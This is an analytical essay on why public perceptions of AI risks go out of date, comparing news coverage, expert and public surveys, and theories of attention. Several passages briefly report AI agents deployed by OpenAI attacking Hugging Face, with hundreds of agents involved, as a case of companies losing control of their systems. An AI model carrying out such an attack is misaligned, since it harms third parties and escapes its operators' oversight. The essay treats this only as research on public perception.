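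The table also doesn't show that public pictures now go out of date faster, although the two newest are among the three quickest. A picture that formed in July 2026 could be in the table by December 2026 only if it went out of date within months. Some fears that became popular in 2024 or 2025 may last as long as the fear of superintelligence did, but they aren't in the table yet because nothing has contradicted them.

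In five of the eight cases, the first part of the threat model to fail was the cause (who or what would do the harm) or the victim. People were wrong about these before anyone could show that they were wrong about the scale of the harm. So far, the cause has gone out of date in six cases, the mechanism in five, the victim in four, and scale and timing in two each.

Scale may look durable only because few people can measure it. It failed first in just one case, which is also the only case with a reliable count. The tally also depends on wording. Someone who feared "AI" in 2015 named a cause that still fits, while someone who feared "a single machine in one laboratory" did not, though both may have had much the same thing in mind.

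### What newspapers cover in other countries

Most of the evidence behind these dates is American and follows one danger at a time, so it can't show how attention was divided among them. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles about AI from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model found negative effects of AI in 12,385 of them and sorted each effect into one of the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines dozens of expert lists of AI risks.

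The largest category overall was social, economic and environmental harm, which appeared in from 25 percent of articles in Israel to 45 percent in South Africa. It came first only in South Africa and the United States, but American outlets supplied most of the articles. Malicious use came second overall and first in the other four countries. Misinformation came last of the seven categories in the research papers behind the repository, but in the news it ranked above at least two others, privacy and human-computer interaction.

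Misinformation appeared in only 15 to 22 percent of newspaper articles, depending on the country, and in 46 percent of the research papers. A paper that lists AI's risks usually covers many categories, while a news article covers one or two, so only the ranks are comparable. The repository defines misinformation narrowly, as falsehoods that AI produces by accident. It classes a deliberate election deepfake as malicious use.

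Human-computer interaction got the least coverage, at 9 percent of articles. This category includes overreliance and unsafe use, so most harm to vulnerable chatbot users would fall under it. The sample ends in the month Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI, so the low figure fits the other evidence that attention to this danger came late.

More surprisingly, American outlets on the right mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36 percent of their articles about AI's harms, compared with 25 percent for outlets on the left. But outlets on the right were often complaining that chatbots were slanted against conservatives, while those on the left wrote about mortgage software that turned down Black applicants, or the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff. Counting by category would group these fears together, even though they have different victims and call for different precautions.

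A second study by the same researchers, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), covers 27 countries over the same period. Of 16,312 articles that reported harms, 51 percent discussed "societal" risks, mainly economic harm (25 percent) and deception or manipulation (19 percent). Content safety appeared in 8 percent, less than half the share for deception, even though it includes sexual images made without consent, the most common kind of deepfake. Existential risk appeared in 7 percent, although the period included the extinction warnings of 2023.

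These figures are rough. The language model that sorted the articles scored 0.60 against human labels, where 1 is perfect, and Allaham and colleagues reported only the six of the 12 categories in which it found at least 70 percent of the examples. A larger category could be among the six they left out, so the published order is not a full ranking. Both studies also drew on the same news database and missed most articles behind paywalls, so they aren't two independent confirmations.

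A bigger limitation is that the repository doesn't measure harm. A research paper's mention of a risk counts the same whether the risk has hurt a million people or nobody. Comparing the news with the repository shows where journalists and researchers differ in what they write about, and either group could be wrong.

### What experts and ordinary Americans put first

A survey of experts comes somewhat closer to measuring risk, because experts can say how bad they think each danger is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. For one question, the specialists chose which three of 24 risks worried them most over the next five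 years.

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) is the nearest equivalent for the public. Between April and August 2025, the polling company asked Americans, "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" It put each of 4,565 written answers into one category, based on the concern the person expressed most strongly.

| Rank | Experts: among their three top concerns | Americans: main reason AI is unsafe |
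|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8% | Mistakes and false output, 21% |
| 2 | Concentration of power, 23.5% | Malicious use, 14% |
| 3 | Disinformation and influence, 22.1% | Lack of control and regulation, 12% |
| 4 | Loss of a shared sense of reality, 21.6% | Dependence and loss of critical thinking, 11% |
| 5 | Dangerous AI capabilities, 21.6% | Job loss and economic effects, 9% |

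The percentages in the two columns aren't comparable because each expert made three choices, while each American answer counted once. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have received about 12.5 percent (3 ÷ 24). Their top concern got about twice that, which shows some agreement but nothing close to a consensus.

The clearest difference is concentration of power, which came second among the experts but had no category in the Civiqs results. The closest complaint was that companies chase profit without enough oversight, which Civiqs counted under lack of control. Both groups raised malicious use, but the Americans wrote mostly about scammers, hackers and propaganda, while the experts' top category also includes biological and autonomous weapons. The two groups agree more about false information, which the experts ranked fifth of the 24 risks when they judged severity instead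 of choosing their main concerns.

The Civiqs answers also help check polls that name a danger before asking about it. Only 8 percent of respondents mainly described AI escaping human control, and many of them referred to *Terminator*. In June 2025, in the middle of the Civiqs fieldwork, YouGov (2025) found 43 percent concerned that AI would end the human race. After the break-ins, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. People will endorse both goals when a pollster reads them out, but few seem to think of either one first.

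The poll had no separate categories for self-driving cars or facial recognition. Seven percent mentioned bias, but mostly political bias in chatbots, not mistakes about people with darker skin. Harm to suicidal users had no category either, though the poll ended in the month the Raine family sued. By 2025, many people apparently thought of a chatbot that gets facts wrong when they heard "AI".

Civiqs' question may understate worry about jobs, because the word "unsafe" suits scams better than unemployment. Someone who mentioned both deepfakes and job loss also counted only once. But these problems would have to be very large to turn 8 percent into a majority.

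### Why expert opinion is only a benchmark

The expert survey doesn't justify treating every difference in that table as a public mistake, partly because the experts' ranking changes with the question. Experts ranked overreliance on AI and unsafe use eighth when they chose their main concerns but 20th when they rated severity. The top five risks by severity were also nearly tied, with average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale.

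The panel may be more worried than experts in general. Some members nominated themselves, and they rated severity only for risks in their own specialties. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good record do. If organizations and governments took no further precautions specific to AI, the panel put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. "Catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

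1 − 0.9^18 = 0.85, or 85 percent

The risks aren't independent, since one disaster could involve several of them. Saeri and colleagues warn that nobody estimated the combined probability. That probability could be as low as about 22 percent, the highest figure for any single risk, if the same events accounted for all of them. Such a wide range is a reason to use the survey to compare risks, not to predict the number of disasters.

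Expert judgments go out of date too, as the surveys of AI researchers and the 2013 job scores showed. The Delphi panel finished eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and its five-year forecasts run to 2030. Disagreement between the public and the experts is a good reason to look for direct evidence, but it doesn't show who is right.

### How people follow older risks

Causes of death are a better test of attention because governments count deaths. In 1979 Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared newspaper coverage of different causes of death with how many Americans died of each. Their best-known result, quoted in Seenthis' *Charting Death*, is that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicides, but homicides got about three times as many articles. Per death, homicide therefore got roughly 3,000 times as many articles as disease.

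Readers' beliefs had the same slant. According to *Medicine in the Popular Press*, people's estimates in that research closely followed newspaper coverage but didn't correlate with actual deaths. This doesn't prove that newspapers caused the error, since editors may print what readers already fear. In an earlier experiment, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, and couldn't correct for this when asked to (*Judged frequency of lethal events*, 1978).

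The pattern has lasted. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared US deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with their coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of the deaths and got 7 percent of the coverage. In the New York Times, the distortion ratio was 43 for homicide and over 18,000 for terrorism, which killed 16 people that year. The ratio of at least 10 for political deepfakes in 2019 looks modest by comparison, though it is based on an assumed share of coverage.

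Those ratios describe a single year. Whether coverage rises when a danger grows is closer to the question of lag. Isch's *Death in the news* studied this for 14 causes of death between 1999 and 2020. The data included 823,406 newspaper articles, according to Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*. Changes in the number of deaths accounted for only about 2 percent of the changes in coverage. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) likewise found almost no correlation between the rank of causes of death by mortality and their rank in one large news database.

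So a loose connection between attention and harm is normal and not unique to AI. The 2 percent figure shouldn't be applied to AI, because nobody has monthly counts of most AI harms. The true figure for AI could be higher, since AI's dangers have changed much faster than the danger of heart disease, and journalists are less likely to miss a large change.

### Statistics, sudden events and forecasts

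Official statistics make it easier to tell when the public's view of a risk is out of date, but they don't seem to keep that view up to date. Our World in Data notes that in 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said there was more crime than the year before, although crime fell a great deal over that period. Fear of self-driving cars has also been slow to change in response to crash data. Where there were no official statistics, as with sexual deepfakes and chatbots, it was hard to tell at the time that the public's view was lagging.

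Attention followed sudden events much faster than gradual changes. Fear of self-driving cars had risen within weeks of the death in Tempe, and OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face was national news within a day. By contrast, economists took almost three years to document the decline in young people's employment, and Waymo's safety record built up over millions of uneventful miles. Fast reactions can be inaccurate, as the first accounts of the Hugging Face attack were.

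Timing differed most between forecasts and harms that had already happened. Attention led risk by 6 to 12 years for superintelligence, job loss and election deepfakes, which were all predictions when they became popular. It lagged by roughly 1.5 to 6 years for sexual deepfakes, fraud and chatbots, which were already hurting people. Part of this difference is true by definition, because nobody can be late to notice something that hasn't happened yet. A long lead also doesn't prove foresight, because later evidence didn't fit the cause given in any of the three predictions.

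Mistakes about existing harms were easier to avoid than mistakes about future ones. In 2018 nobody could have known who would make the campaign deepfakes of 2026, but Vice had reported in December 2017 that women were already the victims of pornographic ones. The causes-of-death studies are a fair comparison only for mistakes about existing harms, because they count only people who have died.

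## Why public threat models go out of date

Some public threat models of AI were wrong from the start. In 2018 people expected deepfakes to hurt politicians, but most victims were already women in pornographic videos. Other threat models matched the evidence at first but went out of date when the danger changed. Researchers have proposed several explanations for these errors, most of which fit some of the eight cases but not others.

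### Fast-changing technology

When an AI capability first appears, it may be so expensive that only a government or a large company could use it to do harm. Journalists, pollsters and legislators therefore describe the danger as coming from governments and large companies. Then the price falls and other people start using the technology, but the old description remains in surveys, laws and people's beliefs.

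Prices have fallen extremely quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI, has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, the cheapest way to score 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. If prices kept falling at the average rate, a task that cost $1,000 at first would later cost:

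after one year: $1,000 ÷ 13 = $77

after two years: $1,000 ÷ 13² = $5.92

after three years: $1,000 ÷ 13³ = $0.46

A legislature that takes two years to pass a law would therefore be regulating something about 170 times cheaper than when it started.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases its estimate on only five benchmarks, in mathematics, science and games of skill. Useful work often costs more than a benchmark suggests, because somebody has to check the results, and checking doesn't get 13 times cheaper every year. The fall in price also slows, from about 75-fold a year when a capability is new to about 5-fold two years later, so assumptions about who can afford to do harm should go out of date fastest soon after a capability appears.

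Habits of thought are slow to change too. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts for *Method, Mind, and Morality*. Keeping up with new information was one of the four main difficulties they identified. They also warn that people fall back on familiar ways of seeing AI, such as an ordinary tool or a humanlike mind. Most newspaper readers probably don't keep up if even people who work in AI find it hard.

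Falling prices are a good explanation for why threat models of deepfakes went out of date. Schoolchildren could make fake nudes by 2023, and political campaigns were making synthetic attack ads by 2026. Falling prices don't explain the case of facial recognition, where the software improved but police were already relying too heavily on its matches in the first known wrongful arrest. The picture of a single superintelligent machine also lasted for years while AI changed quickly, so fast-changing technology doesn't always make a threat model go out of date quickly.

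### Attention after an event

Another explanation is that people learn about a danger in short bursts and stop updating their picture of it in between. In the best-known version, the economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and down with ecology* (1972) that public attention to a domestic problem usually goes through five stages. The table applies these stages to facial recognition.

| Stage | What happens | Facial recognition |
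|---|---|---|
| Pre-problem | Experts may be alarmed, but few other people notice | Researchers find errors before most people have heard of them |
| Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | A dramatic event causes alarm, and people expect a quick solution | June 2020: companies limit sales to police during protests |
| Realizing the cost | People learn that a solution needs money or sacrifices | 2022: Virginia and New Orleans loosen their restrictions |
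| Gradual decline | People become discouraged or bored, or avoid the subject, and a newer issue takes over | Probably the years after 2020 |
| Post-problem | Interest revives occasionally, and new institutions remain | 2026: lawsuits bring back some attention |

Downs expected only some problems to follow this cycle. These problems usually hurt a minority, often less than 15 percent of the population. They also arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not exciting in themselves, or no longer are. Facial recognition probably meets all three conditions. Job loss doesn't clearly meet the first, because a large share of workers could imagine losing their own jobs. Fear of job loss was near its peak 13 years after the Oxford estimate.

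AI is a poor fit for Downs's claim that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than afterward. Sexual deepfakes became easier to make after they were widely known, and the largest known episode, on X, came about two years after the fake images of Taylor Swift. Public attention can fade just as the harm becomes common when a technology keeps getting cheaper.

Downs based the cycle on his own observations, not on data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organization. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare activity before and after that decade, it was on average 66 percent higher afterward. Activity tended to peak during or just after the peak in public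 concern.

This pattern suggests how an old threat model can survive. Governments act when concern is high, and the agencies and laws they create outlast the concern. For example, the first election deepfake laws, from 2019, were still in force when campaigns began posting deepfakes under their own names. The parallel is limited because reorganizing an agency isn't the same as paying attention to a problem, and decades are long compared with the history of public concern about AI.

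### How fast attention fades

Cristian Candia and colleagues (2019) described the fading of attention mathematically, though they studied scientific papers, patents, songs, films and biographies, not dangers. In their model, people talk about something new, and some of that talk leaves behind records, such as articles and books. Talk fades quickly and records fade slowly. Plus' *How do we remember and forget*, an article from a mathematics magazine, gives the resulting formula:

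S(t) = N ÷ (p + r − q) × [(p − q) × e^(−(p + r)t) + r × e^(−qt)]

S(t) is the attention left at time t, and N is the initial attention. Talk fades at rate p and turns into records at rate r, and records fade at rate q.

In an invented example, a scandal gets 1,000 articles a week at its peak, and the weekly rates are p = 0.5, r = 0.1 and q = 0.02.

| Weeks after the peak | Articles due to talk | Articles due to records | Total |
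|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 549 | 74 | 623 |
| 3 | 165 | 134 | 299 |
| 5 | 50 | 147 | 197 |
| 12 | 1 | 135 | 136 |
| 52 | 0 | 61 | 61 |

Four fifths of the attention disappears in five weeks, but some of it is still there a year later.

Candia and colleagues measured time in years, which is too coarse for news. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (Igarashi, Okada and colleagues, 2022) used daily views of English Wikipedia articles about earthquakes, plane crashes, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of well-known people. In all five groups, views typically went from fast to slow decline 10 or 11 days after the peak. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) used a different formula and found a similar change after public figures died, at about 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter.

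The exact shape of the curve is uncertain, because Igarashi and colleagues' formula fitted only slightly better than older ones, and slightly worse in two groups. The researchers also left out events that drew the most attention five or more days after they happened. Their results therefore apply to sudden events, such as a fatal crash, but not to gradual ones, such as a decline in junior hiring.

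If AI news fades in the same way, corrections will usually come too late to reach most of the audience. The first accounts of the Hugging Face break-in described one rogue agent, and METR's finding that hundreds took part came 36 days after OpenAI's admission. Unless METR's report drew a new burst of attention, far fewer people would have read the correction than the original story. Nobody seems to have measured this, but pollsters could ask people how many agents they think were involved.

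Fear can last much longer than attention, however. A year after the death in Tempe, 71 percent of American drivers were still afraid to ride in a self-driving car, although coverage of the accident must have fallen long before. The decay model describes when people stop reading about a danger, which may be long before they stop believing in it.

Events can also change who takes part in a discussion. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3.8 million tweets from the two months after ChatGPT's release. The tone became more critical mainly because skeptics joined in, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. People with programming and mathematical skills tended to join early and be positive, while those in writing jobs came later and were more skeptical. Twitter users aren't typical of the public, but the study is a good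 reason not to treat a change in the tone of coverage as a change in opinion.

### Vivid cases

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a mental shortcut they called availability. In one experiment, people heard a list of 39 names, made up of either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Afterward, 80 of 99 people wrongly thought the list had more names of the sex that was famous.

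Availability explains how one person can misjudge a danger, but not how a threat model spreads through the public. Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed an explanation in 1988, which they called the social amplification of risk. News of an event passes through journalists, scientists, officials, campaigners and friends, each of whom can make it seem more or less serious. Their reactions have further effects, such as lawsuits, new rules or a loss of trust in similar products, which also become news.

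In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein added that people often take a claim more seriously because others seem to believe it, and may keep quiet about their doubts to protect their reputations. Both reactions make the belief look more widespread than it is, which persuades more people. Campaigners who understand this can start the process deliberately by publicizing a well-chosen case.

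If these accounts are right, the public picture should resemble the most memorable case, even when that case is unusual. The chatbot case fits this prediction well, because the best-known victim used a companion app, while most people seeking company from AI used general assistants. Sexual deepfakes suggest that how widely a case is publicized matters as much as how vivid it is. The images were shocking from the start, but most victims had good reasons not to publicize them, and a mass audience paid attention only when the victim was Taylor Swift. The Cruise accident of 2023, in which a driverless taxi dragged a woman along a street, fits less well. It was vivid, but it barely changed the results of AAA's poll.

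A danger can be vivid even when there are no real cases of it. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books about superintelligence contain wonderful stories, which make the subject easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk. The warning is fair, but a danger that is easy to talk about may still be a large one.

The main weakness of this explanation is that almost any case looks vivid once it is famous. For a stricter test, researchers could ask people to rate short descriptions of incidents for vividness, without telling them how much coverage each had received, and then check whether the ratings matched the coverage.

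### Does one fear crowd out another?

People might have a limited capacity for worry. If so, headlines about extinction would make them less concerned about biased software or lost jobs, and their understanding of those dangers would go out of date from neglect. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

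*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 9,300 were in the US and 1,500 in Britain. Some read five headlines and opening lines about catastrophic risks from AI, others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

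The table shows how the ratings of people who read about catastrophic risks differed from those of the control group. Participants in the first and third experiments judged what AI was capable of causing. Participants in the second and third judged how likely present harms were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

| Rating | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
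| AI can cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Present harms are likely (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Present harms would have a large impact (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, which makes some apparently large effects likely by chance, so significance here is adjusted for the number of tests. The headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible. Only the drop of 0.42 supports the idea that the headlines distracted people from present harms, and it didn't recur in the third and largest experiment. In the first experiment, reading about catastrophe also made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an internet forum post, cites the study as evidence that one worry about AI usually supports another.

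That is good evidence that reading a few headlines doesn't use up a person's concern. It is weaker evidence about years of coverage, because participants read only five short items. They also came from an opt-in panel, and they could rate every danger 9 out of 10, so the ratings don't show how they would divide their limited time among the dangers.

A survey experiment also can't show what happens where space or time is limited. A newspaper has one front page, and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. An hour of testimony about extinction might replace an hour about facial recognition even if every voter stayed as worried about both as before.

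For *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 Swedish opinion pieces about AI and found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 on, a period that included the extinction warnings of 2023. This is a little evidence that the warnings didn't take newspaper space from present harms, but the sample is small and politicians wrote only 14 of the pieces. A better test of lawmakers' attention would be to count the hours of hearings on each danger before and after the warnings. If extinction took time from present harms, the hours spent on present harms should have fallen while the total stayed about the same.

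### Who gains from alarm

Some people benefit when the public is afraid. A company can sell protection, a campaign group can raise money, a politician can blame a scandal on AI, and a newspaper can attract readers. If these groups determine which dangers become well known, public attention would probably lean toward the dangers publicized by the best-organized groups, whatever the evidence.

Simon and Altay attribute the alarm about AI and elections partly to self-serving claims by industry and academics, competition for attention and political opportunism. They also cite sincere concern and a tendency to assume that a new technology determines what happens in society. They see the alarm as another example of what the psychologist Amy Orben called the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which people repeatedly overreact to something new and learn little from the previous time.

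They also give a psychological reason that doesn't involve self-interest. People tend to think the media influences others more easily than it influences them. A voter who feels sure of spotting a deepfake may still expect millions of others to fall for it. This could explain why the fear was so widespread even though few people said a fake had changed their own vote. Specialists were worried too, with 86 percent of AI researchers in one survey seriously concerned about AI and false information.

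Deeptrace sold detection software, so its warnings about political deepfakes fit the idea that commercial interests shape threat models. But the Vice reporters who first covered deepfakes also needed readers, and they described the victims correctly, so a commercial motive doesn't necessarily make a threat model wrong.

The sharper dispute is about the AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi describe a common criticism that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms and suits technology companies. It could suit them by making their products sound powerful to investors, and by encouraging strict safety rules that large companies may be able to afford more easily than small ones. It could also shift attention to a danger that nobody can sue them over yet.

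However, warnings can lead to rules that slow a company down, and lawyers can quote the warnings. Philosophers and outside scientists also made the argument before the companies did. A company could also profit from a true warning.

Companies' behavior is a rough test of whether self-interest alone decides what they say. If it did, they would emphasize distant catastrophes and play down harms that lead to lawsuits. Consistent with this, their leaders signed the 2023 extinction statement, and OpenAI denies causing Adam Raine's death. But OpenAI also published estimates of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning, and admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Those disclosures are hard to explain as marketing, although OpenAI may have made them partly because it expected the facts to come out anyway.

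### Party loyalty

Few people have time to study AI policy, so many may adopt the views of politicians they trust. If so, the views of the two parties' supporters should diverge once their leaders disagree, and the national average may hardly change.

In Pew's surveys, the partisan gap in concern about AI has reversed. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*. By 2025 the parties were nearly level, at 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats. Roser reports that in June 2026 the figures were 49 percent for Republicans and 56 percent for Democrats.

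The change since 2025 fits the explanation reasonably well. President Trump supported rapid AI development, and concern rose among Democrats but not among Republicans, while the national figure changed by only two points. The rise between 2021 and 2023 doesn't fit, because concern grew in both parties after ChatGPT's release.

Party leaders probably didn't cause the Republicans' earlier worry either. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* suggests another explanation, that conservatives are less comfortable with AI taking on important tasks. But a stable difference in values can't explain why the gap later disappeared and then reversed.

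Another possibility is that people worry more when the other party is in power. Republicans were more worried when Joe Biden was president, and Democrats were more worried when Trump was. Tech Brew also reports that in 2025, 36 percent of Democrats trusted the US government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. If the gap in worry depends on who controls the White House, it should reverse again soon after a Democrat becomes president, even if neither party changes its AI policy.

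Party loyalty better explains who worries about AI than what they worry about. It could still make part of a threat model go out of date, for instance if Republicans mostly hear about chatbots with a liberal bias and Democrats mostly hear about software that misidentifies Black people.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

Some threat models may look wrong because people acted on them. Someone warns of a danger, governments or companies take precautions, and the harm doesn't happen. People who remember the warning but not the precautions conclude that the danger was never real, and may ignore the next warning.

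The year 2000 computer bug is the classic example. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that computers would confuse 2000 with 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on January 1, 2000. Some people concluded that the repairs had prevented serious failures, while others thought the money had been wasted on a false alarm.

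The difficulty is that the benefit of a warning depends on something nobody can observe:

harm prevented = harm without the warning − harm that occurred

Researchers usually address this problem by looking at places where people ignored the warning. Countries such as Italy and South Korea spent much less on the year 2000 bug and also had few problems, which suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect because those countries also used software that companies elsewhere had repaired.

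Comparing the companies that *Gender Shades* named with those it didn't gives fairly good evidence that its warning about facial recognition worked. The evidence is weaker for election deepfakes, because they also caused little trouble in 2018 and 2020, when there were few precautions. Superintelligence has no comparison group, because everyone lives on the same planet and heard the same warnings.

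Anyone who defends a failed prediction by saying that a precaution prevented the harm should be able to name the precaution and show that the harm was greater where it was missing. Otherwise, the same defense could excuse any false alarm. Warnings can also make a danger worse. For example, publicity about deepfakes can help politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

### Can people be right to worry and wrong about the details?

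These explanations concern the details of public threat models, which can be wrong even when the general judgment is right. A homeowner who expects a burglary but has a fire instead was still sensible to buy insurance. Similarly, someone who expected one rogue machine and then read about 700 agents was wrong about the cause but had reason to think that companies might lose control of their systems.

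People in both parties also share the general judgment. Roser notes that only about one in ten people in each party are more excited than concerned about AI. When people see a powerful technology changing quickly and don't know which danger will turn out to be serious, they have good reason to be cautious about all of it.

People may also have followed the news and stayed about as worried as before because it didn't surprise them much. Someone who already expected in 2023 that AI systems would misbehave had no reason to become more worried when they did so in 2026.

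Polls can stay equally flat whether people expected the news or never heard it. Pollsters could tell the difference by asking people what they expect to happen over the next year, then asking the same people later what they think did happen. The response to self-driving cars is a reason to doubt that the public is simply well prepared. The evidence was good and should have made people who feared crashes less afraid, but trust in fully automated cars fell.

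General worry about AI may be enough to justify general precautions, such as outside testing of new models and mandatory reporting of serious incidents, because these help against many dangers at once. More specific choices depend on the details of the danger. For example, a parent worried about AI has to decide whether to take away the companion app, ChatGPT or both.
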